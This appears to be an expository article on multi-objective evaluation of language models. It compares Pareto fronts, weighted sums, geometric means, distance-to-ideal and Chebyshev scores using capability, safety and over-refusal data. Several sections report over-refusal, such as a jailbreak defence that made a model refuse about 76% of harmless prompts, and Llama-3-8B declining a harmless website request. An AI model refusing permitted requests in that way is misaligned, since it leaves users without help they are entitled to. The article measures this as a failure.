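# Pareto optimality and weighted sums in the evaluation of AI systems with conflicting objectives

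## What do a Pareto front and a weighted sum each say about a set of models?

Multi-objective evaluation compares systems on two or more scores, where the system that does best on one score may not do best on another. In artificial intelligence, the systems are usually language models, which are programs that answer written requests. Buyers want a language model to be capable, to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm, and to answer harmless requests even when the wording sounds alarming.

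Suppose an evaluator has several finished models and a table of such scores. If one model has the highest score in every column, it is the best. Usually no model does, and the evaluator has two main options. The first is to keep the columns separate and remove only the models for which some other model scores at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. The remaining models form a Pareto front. The second is to multiply each column by a weight and add up each model's results. This gives every model a single number, called a weighted sum, by which all the models can be ranked.

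### What the scores measure

An objective is a quality on which the evaluator judges a system, and its score is the number measured for it. The score for capability is most often the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, such as the mathematical word problems in GSM8K. Such a score can be narrow. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 elementary operations such as sorting and adding, and some models in the Qwen2.5 family scored over 95% on GSM8K but under 75% on the elementary tasks. Other evaluators prefer a broader rating. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses each model's score on LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between that score and its own measure of safety.

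Researchers generally measure safety by counting refusals of harmful questions, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes, though some newer work also gives credit for explaining the refusal. One benchmark of this kind, FORTRESS, contains 500 prompts that experts wrote to draw out dangerous help with topics such as weapons, terrorism and crime. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a vendor's account of its own model, each prompt has its own list of yes-or-no criteria, about seven on average, and a second language model acts as judge.

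A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a safety score of this kind. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one defence against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) cut the success rate of attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct to 5.46%, but the defended model also refused 75.96% of the harmless prompts in the test. Evaluators therefore measure over-refusal separately. OR-Bench does this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to help a user create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. FORTRESS pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also tests models on both harmful and harmless sets, so that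 a model that has merely become more reluctant to answer isn't mistaken for one that has become safer.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two failures as conditional probabilities:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

Lower is better for both the over-refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate, so an evaluator can subtract each from 1 to put them beside a capability score, where higher is better. The rates also depend on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges and found that over-refusal rates barely changed between them, while judgments of harmful compliance differed substantially.

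### Dominance, front and weighted sum

Write s₁(x), …, sₘ(x) for the scores of model x on m objectives, with higher always better. Model x *Pareto dominates* model y when x is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) for every i, and sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(y) for some j.

The *Pareto front* of a set of models M is the subset that no member of M dominates:

F(M) = { x in M : no y in M dominates x }.

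Each model in F(M) is Pareto optimal relative to the set M and the chosen objectives. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give the same definitions with the inequalities reversed, because they minimise every objective. They also prove that every finite, non-empty set has a non-empty front. Dominance has no cycles, so removing the dominated models always leaves at least one model.

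A *weighted sum* is

W(x) = w₁s₁(x) + … + wₘsₘ(x),

where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Evaluators usually choose weights that add up to 1, which keeps W on the same scale as the scores. The weighted sum is the simplest *scalarisation*, the general name for any rule that turns several scores into one number. Srivastava and colleagues use a different one, the harmonic mean, to combine accuracy with brevity.

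The idea of dominance is older than the mathematics of optimisation. Francis Edgeworth applied formal mathematics to economic decisions in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), and Vilfredo Pareto, in his manual of political economy of 1906, described a position from which no small move could benefit every member of a society at once. According to *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012), Tjalling Koopmans defined an "efficient" combination of outputs in the theory of production in 1951. In the same year, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker brought the idea into mathematics, in what seems to be the field's first treatment of optimising several functions together. Neither paper mentions Pareto. The economist Ian Little had written of a Pareto "optimum" in 1950, but the earliest optimisation journal articles that Ehrgott could find using the term date from 1970. One result is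 that "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated", "admissible" and "Pareto optimal" all express the same idea.

Pareto's coordinates were the satisfactions of different people, so a change that raised some and lowered none was morally appealing in itself. In the evaluation of AI systems, the coordinates are different scores of one model, so dominance is a comparison of measurements and is only as meaningful as those measurements are.

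### Four models

The following invented models have a capability score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The last two columns give weighted sums, with the weight on capability first.

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the front | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | yes | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | yes | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.68 | yes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
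| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |

C dominates D because it beats D by 0.08 on both objectives. In each of the other five pairs, one model is ahead on capability and the other on safety. For instance, A beats C by 0.22 on capability but loses by 0.18 on safety. The front is therefore A, B and C.

At equal weights A scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. B reaches the same total from the opposite side, C follows with 0.68 and D comes last with 0.60. (C in fact comes first under no choice of weights at all, a peculiarity that the next section explains.)

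The Pareto front assumes less than the weighted sum. Anyone who accepts the two scores and wants more of each has a reason to drop D, however they weigh capability against safety. Without such a weighting, the front can't rank A against B, so it gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. A weighted sum compares every pair, though some may tie, but the evaluator has to set a rate of exchange between the scores. At equal weights, a loss of 0.10 on safety cancels a gain of 0.10 on capability. With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, it takes a loss of 0.40 on safety to cancel the same gain, and A ranks first by a clear margin. A later section discusses where such weights could come from.

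Emmerich and Deutz describe the difference as one of timing. In what they call an a priori method, the decision maker states preferences first and the procedure returns a best option. In an a posteriori method, the decision maker sees the undominated options and the trade-offs between them before choosing. The a posteriori method suits someone who does not yet know how steep the trade-offs are, but it requires someone to make the final choice, and a public leaderboard has no such decision maker.

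The weighted sum agrees with Pareto dominance when every weight is positive. If x dominates y, then W(x) > W(y), because no term of the sum is smaller for x and at least one is larger. C therefore outranks D at any positive weights, and the model in first place always lies on the front. Emmerich and Deutz state that the model in first place lies on the front for all non-negative weights, which is slightly too broad. With a weight of 0 on safety, a model with scores (0.90, 0.40) would tie with A for first place although A dominates it.

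The weighted sum and the front can disagree below first place. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, D scores 0.60 and B scores 0.58, so D ranks above B even though B is on the front and D is not. This happens whenever the weight on capability exceeds 0.75. The two results are consistent, since D is off the front because C dominates it, and C has no bearing on how D compares with B. But models in the lower half of a weighted ranking are not necessarily dominated.

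### The same two methods on real scores

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models with openly available weights and plotted a Pareto front on OR-Bench. They list two error rates for each of five models, all small and now several generations old. The third column below is the sum of the two rates, which weights them equally. Lower is better in all three columns.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Sum | Dominated, among the five, by |
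|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.96 | none |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 9.47 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 11.42 | Qwen, Falcon |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 29.97 | none |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 52.40 | Qwen, Falcon, Llama |

As in the invented example, a model off the front (Llama) has a much better sum than a model on it (DeepSeek). DeepSeek is on the front because its over-refusal rate is about half a percentage point lower than Qwen's, even though its harmful compliance rate is nearly 30%. Dominance depends only on which of two numbers is larger, not on the size of the gap. The sum does include the size of the gap, but using it means assuming that one point of over-refusal is exactly as bad as one point of harmful compliance.

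Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was practically zero (r = −0.032). This is consistent with the "tradeoff" in the paper's title because the correlation covers every model, including those like Airavata that do badly on both measures, and not just the models on the front. Along a front with two objectives, any step that improves one score must worsen the other, because if a step improved both, one model would dominate the other.

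Equal-weight sums are common in practice, though they are sometimes not labelled as such. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark on requests for help with computer security, takes as its main measure "refusal quality", defined as the rate of correct compliance plus the rate of correct refusal, minus 1. A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that answers everything also scores 0, so the measure rewards neither blanket policy. This is a sensible property for a headline figure, but the measure still gives equal weight to refusing a legitimate defender and assisting an attacker, and a hospital's security team might not accept that weighting. The benchmark also reports separate scores for usefulness and for threat, which readers with other priorities can weight differently.

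The Pareto front and the weighted sum differ more when there are more objectives. *DeepSight* (2026) scores 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk and ranks all 14 by their overall average, with about 13 percentage points between first and last. Eight different models hold the best results on the nine dimensions. A model with the sole top score on any dimension cannot be dominated, so unless some of those top scores are ties, at least eight models are on the front and it rules out at most six.

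### Comparing finished models and making new ones

In all these cases the models already exist, so evaluation means comparing models in a finite list, and both methods are easy to carry out exactly. An evaluator needs to check at most 210 pairs to find the front of 21 models, and faster procedures exist for long lists. Emmerich and Deutz contrast such small finite sets with large or continuous spaces of possible solutions, where nobody can list the options and an algorithm has to search for good ones. Training a model is a search of this kind, in which the developer adjusts an enormous number of internal parameters and may use a weighted sum of objectives as the target to improve.

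The same weighted sum can be used to choose among existing models or to train a new one, but its guarantees differ. An evaluator can always find the highest weighted sum on a finite list, and if all the weights are positive, the model that has it is Pareto optimal within the list. A training run usually stops short of the best attainable value, so the resulting model may be worse on every objective than one that a longer or luckier run would have produced.

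Developers also use weights in training, where changing them produces a different model. An evaluator who changes the weights may change the order of A, B, C and D, but A still scores 0.90 and 0.50. Training weights need not apply to the objectives that the evaluator later scores. Zhang and colleagues, for example, weight individual harmful training examples according to how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembles its representation of harmless prompts that it tends to refuse. They then measure safety and over-refusal on the trained model.

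This is why evidence about one setting transfers poorly to the other. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they studied represent harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones in overlapping ways, and they conclude that training against jailbreaks raises over-refusal unless the developer intervenes. Their conclusion is about how one model changes during training. It is compatible with Qwen-2.5-7B's low rates of both errors, since Qwen and Llama differ in their data and training methods, among other things. Conversely, the near-zero correlation across 21 models does not show that the developer of any one of them could reduce harmful compliance without increasing over-refusal.

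A developer can sometimes produce a new point without any training. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* gives FORTRESS results for one model with and without a system message, a standing instruction that the vendor's service adds to every conversation. With the message, the model scored 67.0 on safety against harmful prompts and 96.4 on helpfulness with harmless ones. Without it, the scores were 55.4 and 97.4. Neither version dominates the other, so a front would include both. The version with the message has the higher weighted sum unless helpfulness carries more than about 92% of the weight. The vendor was testing its own product, but the results illustrate how two versions can both be on a front even though one has the higher weighted sum under almost any weights people are likely to choose.

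Adding a model can also change earlier results. If someone releases a model E with scores of 0.72 and 0.70, E dominates C, and C drops off the front although C itself has not changed. At equal weights, E scores 0.71 and takes first place from A and B, which both stay on the front.

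## Which good compromises can a weighted sum never rank first?

Model C scores 0.68 on both capability and safety and is on the Pareto front of the four invented models, but no choice of weights puts it first. Any model that ranks first under positive weights is Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal models, like C, don't rank first under any weights.

As the last section showed, the winner under positive weights is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. If some weights may be 0, the winner is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no rival is strictly better on every objective. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) cites Zadeh (1963) for this result.

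### Why only the outer edge can win

If capability has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w) on a plot with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Changing the weights tilts the line. Raising the sum moves it up and to the right without tilting it, and the last model it touches ranks first. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter for engineers, shows the same picture for objectives to minimise, where the line moves down and to the left until it is tangent to the front. If the front has a dent, the line passes any model inside the dent before it last touches a model on one side or the other, so no choice of weights ranks the model inside first.

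A weighted sum can rank model x first, perhaps in a tie, exactly when no point in the convex hull of the models' scores is better than x on every objective. The hull consists of every weighted average of those scores. With two objectives, it is the area inside a rubber band around the points. If some point q in the hull is better than x on every objective, then W(q) > W(x) for any weights. Since q is an average of the models' scores, W(q) is the same average of their weighted sums. At least one model therefore has a sum as high as W(q), so x isn't first. Conversely, if no point in the hull is better than x on every objective, then by the separating hyperplane theorem some straight line passes through x with the whole hull on or below it. The slope of that line gives weights that rank x first or tied for first. With more objectives, the same argument works with a plane or hyperplane in place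 of the line.

A Pareto-optimal model is *supported* if it ranks first under some non-negative weights, and *unsupported* otherwise. By the argument above, it is unsupported exactly when some weighted average of the models' scores beats its own score on every objective.

In the example, A's weighted sum is 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w, B's is 0.9 − 0.4w, and C's is 0.68 for every w.

| Weight on capability (w) | A | B | C | Place of C among the three |
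|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 | second |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 | second |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | third |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | second |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.68 | second |

For any weight w, the weighted sums of A and B add up to 1.40, so at least one of them is 0.70 or higher. C's weighted sum is always below 0.70, so C never ranks first. C ranks last when the weights are nearly equal, between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55.

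C is just below the line from A to B. The two scores of any point on that line add up to 1.40, and C's add up to 1.36. Model E from the end of the last section, with scores of 0.72 and 0.70, is just above the line and therefore supported. But E comes first only when w is between about 0.48 and 0.53, so an evaluator who chose 0.6 would not rank it first. Rescaling a column, say from fractions to percentages, can't put C first, because it has the same effect as changing the weights. Multiplying the two scores does put C first, with 0.462 against 0.450 for A and B, and the next section covers scores of that kind.

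An unsupported model isn't necessarily a good compromise, though. If the list contained only A, B and a model with 0.51 on both objectives, that model would also be on the front, since A is worse on safety and B is worse on capability. But few buyers would mind losing it, because it falls short of the line from A to B by 0.19 on each score, while C falls short by 0.02.

Not every real front has a dent. Of the five models from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit in the last section, Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek are on the front. Qwen lies between the other two on both error rates, so it is the only one that could be unsupported. But it has the lowest weighted sum of errors whenever the weight on over-refusal is between about 2% and 98%, because it gives up very little on either measure.

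### Evenly spaced weights and uneven results

When the models don't exist yet, a developer who wants several different balances can run the optimisation once for each of several weights and hope that the results spread out along the front. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examined this technique. Specialists already knew that it yields points from all parts of the front only when the front is convex, and Das and Dennis gave a geometrical argument for why. (The word "convex" here comes from minimisation. When higher scores are better, the equivalent front bulges outwards.)

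They also explained a second difficulty, which arises even on convex fronts. Evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced points, because a weight determines the slope of the front at the chosen point, not the point's position along the front. Where the front curves gently, its slope changes slowly, so a small change in the weight moves the solution a long way, while a large change may hardly move it where the front bends sharply.

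Suppose the best attainable safety at capability c is 1 − c², with c between 0 and 1. This front bulges outwards, so every point on it is supported. Setting its slope, −2c, equal to −w/(1 − w) gives c = w/(2(1 − w)) until w reaches 2/3, after which c stays at 1. Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produce models with capabilities of 0, 0.17, 0.50, 1 and 1. The last two runs duplicate each other, and no run lands between 0.50 and 1, where safety drops from 0.75 to 0. To get capabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, the developer would need weights of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.67, and could work those out only by knowing the shape of the front in advance.

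Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, turn this into a method for choosing weights. They define the speed at which the solution moves along the front as the weight changes, add up the speed to get the distance travelled, and pick weights that divide this distance into equal parts. In the example above, capability rises by 0.5 per unit of weight near w = 0 and by 4.5 per unit just before w = 2/3. When the front's shape is unknown, their algorithm alternates between solving the problem at the current weights and re-estimating the distances. They report that it covered the front more evenly than other methods in tests that included language-model alignment, which is training a model to behave as its developers intend.

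Better spacing doesn't make an unsupported point reachable, since the method still maximises a weighted sum each time. Kim and de Weck (2005) do report finding solutions in non-convex regions by adapting the weights, but their method also imposes extra inequality constraints on the search, and without such constraints no sequence of weights could get there. (A later section discusses changing the weights during training.)

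### When can training reach the whole front?

Whether a trained network has unsupported points depends on the shape of its front, which is hard to observe. Hu and colleagues worked this out for a simple case, a linear network with one layer shared by k tasks and a separate output for each task, trained to minimise squared error. They asked whether every point on the front is the optimum for some set of task weights.

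The answer depends on the width of the shared layer, q. If q is at least k, the network has enough room to do as well as possible on every task at once, so the front shrinks to a single point that any weights reach. Hu and colleagues add that the same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough. If q is smaller than k, the network lacks that room. They analysed the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1, and showed that the attainable results form 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces that cross each other. A balanced Pareto-optimal point can lie in the valley where surfaces meet, and a weighted sum misses it for the same reason that it misses C.

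They also found the condition under which there is no such valley. For q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some of the tasks' best linear predictions can remove every negative correlation between them. Otherwise, weighted sums miss part of the front, given some mild assumptions about its shape. Two tasks always meet this condition, because reversing one prediction makes a negative correlation positive. Three tasks fail it if, for example, the first is positively correlated with the other two but those two are negatively correlated with each other, because at least one negative pair remains whichever signs are reversed. If the predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance of meeting the condition falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. For q = k − 1, there is a similar condition on the inverse of the correlation matrix.

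Hu and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment on a robotics dataset. They used models with a shared layer of width 1 to predict the turning forces on three robot arms, a set of tasks that fails the condition. They fitted 100,000 models with random weights on the three tasks. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where a model does well on one or two arms but worse on the rest, and a large central region stayed empty. Two algorithms designed for several objectives each found a balanced solution in the centre.

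This shows that the problem can occur even in a very simple trained network, but not how often it occurs in large ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only the two extreme widths and only tasks with shared inputs, and that it is unclear whether their techniques extend to non-linear networks.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) nevertheless applies this limit to the policies of language models, meaning the rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. It argues that adding up rewards for values such as safety and helpfulness cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the front, and recommends reporting the objectives separately. This is true of any non-convex region, but the front may not have one. Jiang and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning setting, close to language-model alignment, in which it has none. Developers often add a penalty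 for moving too far from a reference policy, and when each objective includes this penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy is the optimum for some weights. This is because each objective becomes a well-behaved convex function when one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the attainable frequencies form a convex set.

That result applies to the best attainable policies, which can assign any probabilities and are trained to the optimum. Evaluators score finished models from different developers, most of which fall somewhat short of the best attainable, and they use benchmarks rather than the training rewards. C could be unsupported simply because its developer stopped training a little early. So a list of finished models can contain unsupported ones even if the ideal front has no dent.

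### Does random routing make C redundant?

The strongest defence of the weighted sum accepts that C can never win and argues that nobody needs it. Suppose a service sends each query to A or B at random, with equal probability. Its average scores are

- capability: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70
- safety: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

This mixture dominates C. Sending any share of queries between 45% and 55% to A does at least as well as C on both objectives. Random routing can beat any unsupported model in the same way, because a model is unsupported exactly when some average of the models beats it on every objective, and random routing can produce any such average. Hu and colleagues propose the same remedy for training. They combine two networks into one that uses the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t, so its expected loss on every task is the corresponding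 average of the two networks' losses. This fills in the dents in the front, so every point on the new front is optimal for some weights.

The mathematics is sound, but the result is about averages. Half of the queries still go to A, which has a safety score of 0.50. Suppose that safety is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and that each model always treats the same request in the same way. If people send 100 different harmful requests once each, the mixture answers about 30 of them (25 through A and 5 through B) and C answers 32, so the mixture is slightly safer. But if someone resends every request that the service refuses, the chance that a given request has reached A after five attempts is about 97%. A answers half of all harmful requests, so with enough attempts this person gets answers to at least 50 of the 100, while C still answers only 32. Assigning each user permanently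 to one model would prevent this, but then half the users would always get A.

The calculation also works only for scores that are averages over queries. Under a worst-case score, for example, the mixture would do only as well as its weaker component. And a mixture of A and B that would beat C is no help when the evaluator has to pick a single model, perhaps because a hospital will install only one or because a regulator approves models individually.

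A service that can route queries would rarely do so at random. If it could perfectly recognise harmful requests, it could send those to B and everything else to A, and score 0.90 on both objectives. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the actual scores would be lower. The sensible way to measure them is to test the routed system as a whole and add it to the table as a separate model.

Even then, a weighted sum would never rank the random mixture first on its own. The mixture scores 0.70 on both objectives, so it ties with A and B when the weights are equal and comes second at any other weights. The routing argument is a good reason to drop C when mixing is acceptable, but it is no reason to expect a weighted sum to select the balanced alternative.

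### The practical record of plain sums

In training, the weighted sum has worked better than its geometry might suggest. Around 2020, researchers were proposing specialised optimisers for training one network on several tasks. These typically calculate a separate direction of improvement for each task, then combine them so that progress on one task does not undo progress on another. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these optimisers with simply adding up the losses, the error measures that training tries to reduce. Their tests included recognising two overlapping handwritten digits, labelling faces with 40 attributes, and reinforcement learning. Once the team applied standard techniques against overfitting, no specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, which also needed less memory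 and computation. They suggested that the specialised optimisers had appeared to help partly because those optimisers themselves reduce overfitting.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion from large-scale experiments on language and vision tasks. They found that the newer methods, which had been claimed to beat weighted averages of the losses, gave no improvement beyond what traditional optimisation could achieve.

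Later work has narrowed the defence of the plain sum. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) made the digit test harder by having the network classify one digit and reconstruct the other, and most of the specialised methods then beat the plain sum by a significant margin. When the two tasks were alike, the methods performed about equally, and the specialised optimisers' weights were mostly close to 0.5 each, which amounts to a plain sum. On images of street scenes, a specialised method showed no benefit with two tasks but did with three, and the benefit grew when Gama and Grassi raised the number of object categories from 7 to 19. They attribute the difference to interference between tasks, which they measured by how far the tasks' directions of improvement diverged.

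Gama and Grassi found that well-chosen fixed weights could still compete with the specialised methods, so their results are stronger evidence against equal weights than against weighted sums in general. *AutoScale* (2025) reports that many studies have found weighted sums comparable to other optimisers or better, but that finding good weights takes a lot of computation, usually several training runs. In a bias-reduction experiment in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), a weighted sum and an algorithm that doesn't assume convexity produced similar fronts, but the weighted sum needed a more extensive search. In language-model alignment, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes interference between objectives as a persistent failure of methods that combine them into one score. Its corrective method did no better than a weighted sum when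 the objectives were already improving together.

These experiments don't contradict the convex-hull argument, because most of them don't test which compromises a method can reach. For example, Kurin and colleagues compared average accuracy across tasks on the digit test, and one of Gama and Grassi's two main measures was the average gain over separate single-task models. A method can do well on an average without being able to reach every compromise on the front. Hu and colleagues likewise say that they don't dispute the findings of Xin and colleagues, but that the accompanying theory assumes convexity and so doesn't explain why weighted sums work well in modern networks. For an evaluator with a list of finished models, these training results matter even less, because better tuning might have produced a better C but can't change how the existing C ranks against A and B.

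## How do other combined scores treat a weak result?

At equal weights, A outranks C because its lead of 0.22 on capability outweighs its deficit of 0.18 on safety. When a gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another, this is called compensation. In a weighted sum, the rate of compensation is constant, so at equal weights a gain of 0.01 on capability cancels a loss of 0.01 on safety whether the model's safety score is 0.95 or 0.05. An evaluator might want the loss to count for more when the safety score is already low. Other scalarisations vary the rate or rule out compensation.

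The table applies seven rules to A and C, where x is capability and y is safety. Rules that use weights give the two equal weight. The last column shows the safety score A would need to tie with C if its capability stayed at 0.90. A low figure means high capability can make up for very weak safety.

| Rule | Formula | A | C | Safety A needs to catch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | √((x² + y²)/2) | 0.728 | 0.680 | 0.34 |
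| Weighted sum | (x + y)/2 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean | √(xy) | 0.671 | 0.680 | 0.51 |
| Distance to the ideal | 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2) | 0.639 | 0.680 | 0.56 |
| Safety threshold | x, provided that y ≥ 0.6 | excluded | 0.680 | 0.60 |
| Chebyshev | 1 − max(1 − x, 1 − y) | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.68 |
| Lexicographic, safety first | y, with x to break ties | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.68 |

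### Root mean square and geometric mean

On the plot of capability against safety, models with the same root mean square lie on an arc of a circle centred on (0, 0), rather than on a straight line as with a weighted sum. A change in the higher score affects the root mean square more than an equal change in the lower one. For A, a gain of 0.01 in capability offsets a loss of 0.018 in safety. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of 0 would have a root mean square of 0.707 and rank above C.

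An unsupported model never has the highest root mean square, whatever the weights. Some weighted average of the other models' scores beats it on both objectives, and because the arcs bulge outwards, at least one model in that average has a root mean square at least as high as the average's. Some supported models never have the highest root mean square either. E, with scores of 0.72 and 0.70, has the highest weighted sum for a narrow range of weights, but A or B always has a higher root mean square.

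The geometric mean has the opposite bias. Its equal-score lines are hyperbolas that bend towards (0, 0) and approach the axes without touching them. A gain of 0.01 in capability now offsets a loss of only about 0.0055 in A's safety, and a score of 0 on either objective makes the combined score 0. Converting one column from fractions to percentages doesn't change the ranking, since only ratios matter. This is a drawback near zero, where doubling a tiny safety score offsets halving the capability, even though the safety gain could come from a few test questions. For example, a model with 0.90 on capability and 0.01 on safety ties with one that has 0.45 and 0.02.

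The geometric mean can rank some unsupported models first. C is one of them, but with the weighted form, x^w × y^(1 − w), it beats both A and B only when w is between about 0.48 and 0.52.

All these averages belong to one family:

M(x, y) = ((x^ρ + y^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to 2 gives the root mean square, and setting it to 1 gives the plain average. The formula approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lower of the two scores as ρ falls without limit. Across these five cases, A's result drops from 0.728 to 0.700, 0.671, 0.643 and 0.500. C's stays at 0.68 because its two scores are equal, and it overtakes A once ρ falls below about 0.3. Economists use this family of formulas to describe how readily people will swap one good for another. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) adopts it as a way to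 combine objectives, for ρ up to 1 but not 0. By choosing ρ, an evaluator therefore decides how far a strong score can make up for a weak one.

### Distance to the ideal point

Another approach is to measure how far each model falls short of an ideal point, an imagined system with the best possible score on every objective. If the ideal scores are z₁, …, zₘ, the distance is

d(x) = (w₁(z₁ − s₁(x))^p + … + wₘ(zₘ − sₘ(x))^p)^(1/p),

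where p is at least 1 and lower is better. With p = 1 the ranking is the same as for a weighted sum, because each shortfall counts in proportion to its size. As p rises, the largest shortfall has more and more influence. The table uses p = 2, ordinary straight-line distance, and subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better. The equal-score lines are arcs centred on the ideal point (1, 1). At A, a gain of 0.01 on capability makes up for a loss of only 0.002 on safety, since A has little capability left to gain and a lot of safety.

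Büsing, Goetzmann and colleagues (2012), in *Reference Point Methods and Approximation in Multicriteria Optimization*, compare three routes whose fuel use and travel time are (10, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 10). The balanced route, (6, 6), is never the best on a weighted sum, whatever the weights. It ranks first when routes are scored by their straight-line distance from the ideal point, (1, 1), which combines the lowest value of each measure. The balanced route is about 7.1 from that point, and the other two are 9 away. In the same way, C ranks first for p = 2 whenever the weight on capability is between 0.385 and 0.615.

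But straight-line distance doesn't reach every unsupported model. The model from the last section with 0.51 on both objectives is on the front if its only rivals are A and B, but it never comes first at p = 2. It comes first only once p reaches 35. Büsing and colleagues prove that a large enough p always suffices when the scores are whole numbers in a limited range. For two objectives scored in whole percentages, their formula guarantees that any p of 70 or more can reach the whole front. With p that large, the distance depends almost entirely on the largest shortfall.

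Distance also helps when the front is a straight line, as it is for the random mixtures of A and B in the last section. A weighted sum can't single out any of those mixtures. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) shows that with p above 1, each set of weights picks a single point on such a front. For the mixtures, with p = 2 and an ideal point of (0.90, 0.90), the best share of queries to send to A equals the weight on capability, so a weight of 0.6 means sending A 60% of the queries.

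This method requires someone to choose the ideal point, and the choice can change the ranking. A natural choice seems to be the best score that any listed model achieves on each objective. If the list contains only A and C, the ideal is (0.90, 0.68). A falls short by 0.18 on safety alone and C by 0.22 on capability alone, so A is closer. Adding B moves the ideal to (0.90, 0.90). A is then 0.40 short on safety and C is 0.22 short on both objectives, so C is closer at p = 2, even though neither model has changed.

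*Assessing temporal complementarity between three variable energy sources by means of correlation* (2019), an engineering paper on how well energy sources make up for one another's low output, uses a formula that also divides each shortfall by the gap between the best and worst values. If both values come from the models being compared, even the worst model can affect the order of the top models.

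A fixed ideal of (1, 1) avoids this, but only for scores with a natural maximum, which a rating based on users' votes lacks. If the evaluator sets the ideal far beyond anything attainable, the arcs near the real models become almost straight, and the distance behaves like a weighted sum. With an ideal of 2 on both objectives, A would again be slightly closer than C. If the ideal is too low, some models will exceed it, and a distance formula may penalise them for that.

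### The Chebyshev score

As p grows without limit, only the largest weighted shortfall matters:

c(x) = max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ(x)),

with lower again better. This is the Chebyshev score, often spelled Tchebycheff. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both objectives, it ranks models by their weaker score. The equal-score lines are right angles, with the corner where the two weighted shortfalls are equal. Moving away from the corner along either arm improves one objective without changing the result. There is no compensation at all for the worst shortfall, so A's capability of 0.90 is irrelevant at equal weights. It ranks below D, the dominated model with 0.60 on both.

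The Chebyshev score can put any Pareto-optimal model first. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states the classical theorem that a solution is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when some weights make it the best on this score. To find those weights, make each one inversely proportional to the model's shortfall on that objective. A falls short of the ideal by 0.10 on capability and 0.50 on safety, so the weights are 5/6 and 1/6, and both weighted shortfalls are 0.083. Another model could beat that only by being closer to the ideal on both objectives, which would mean dominating A.

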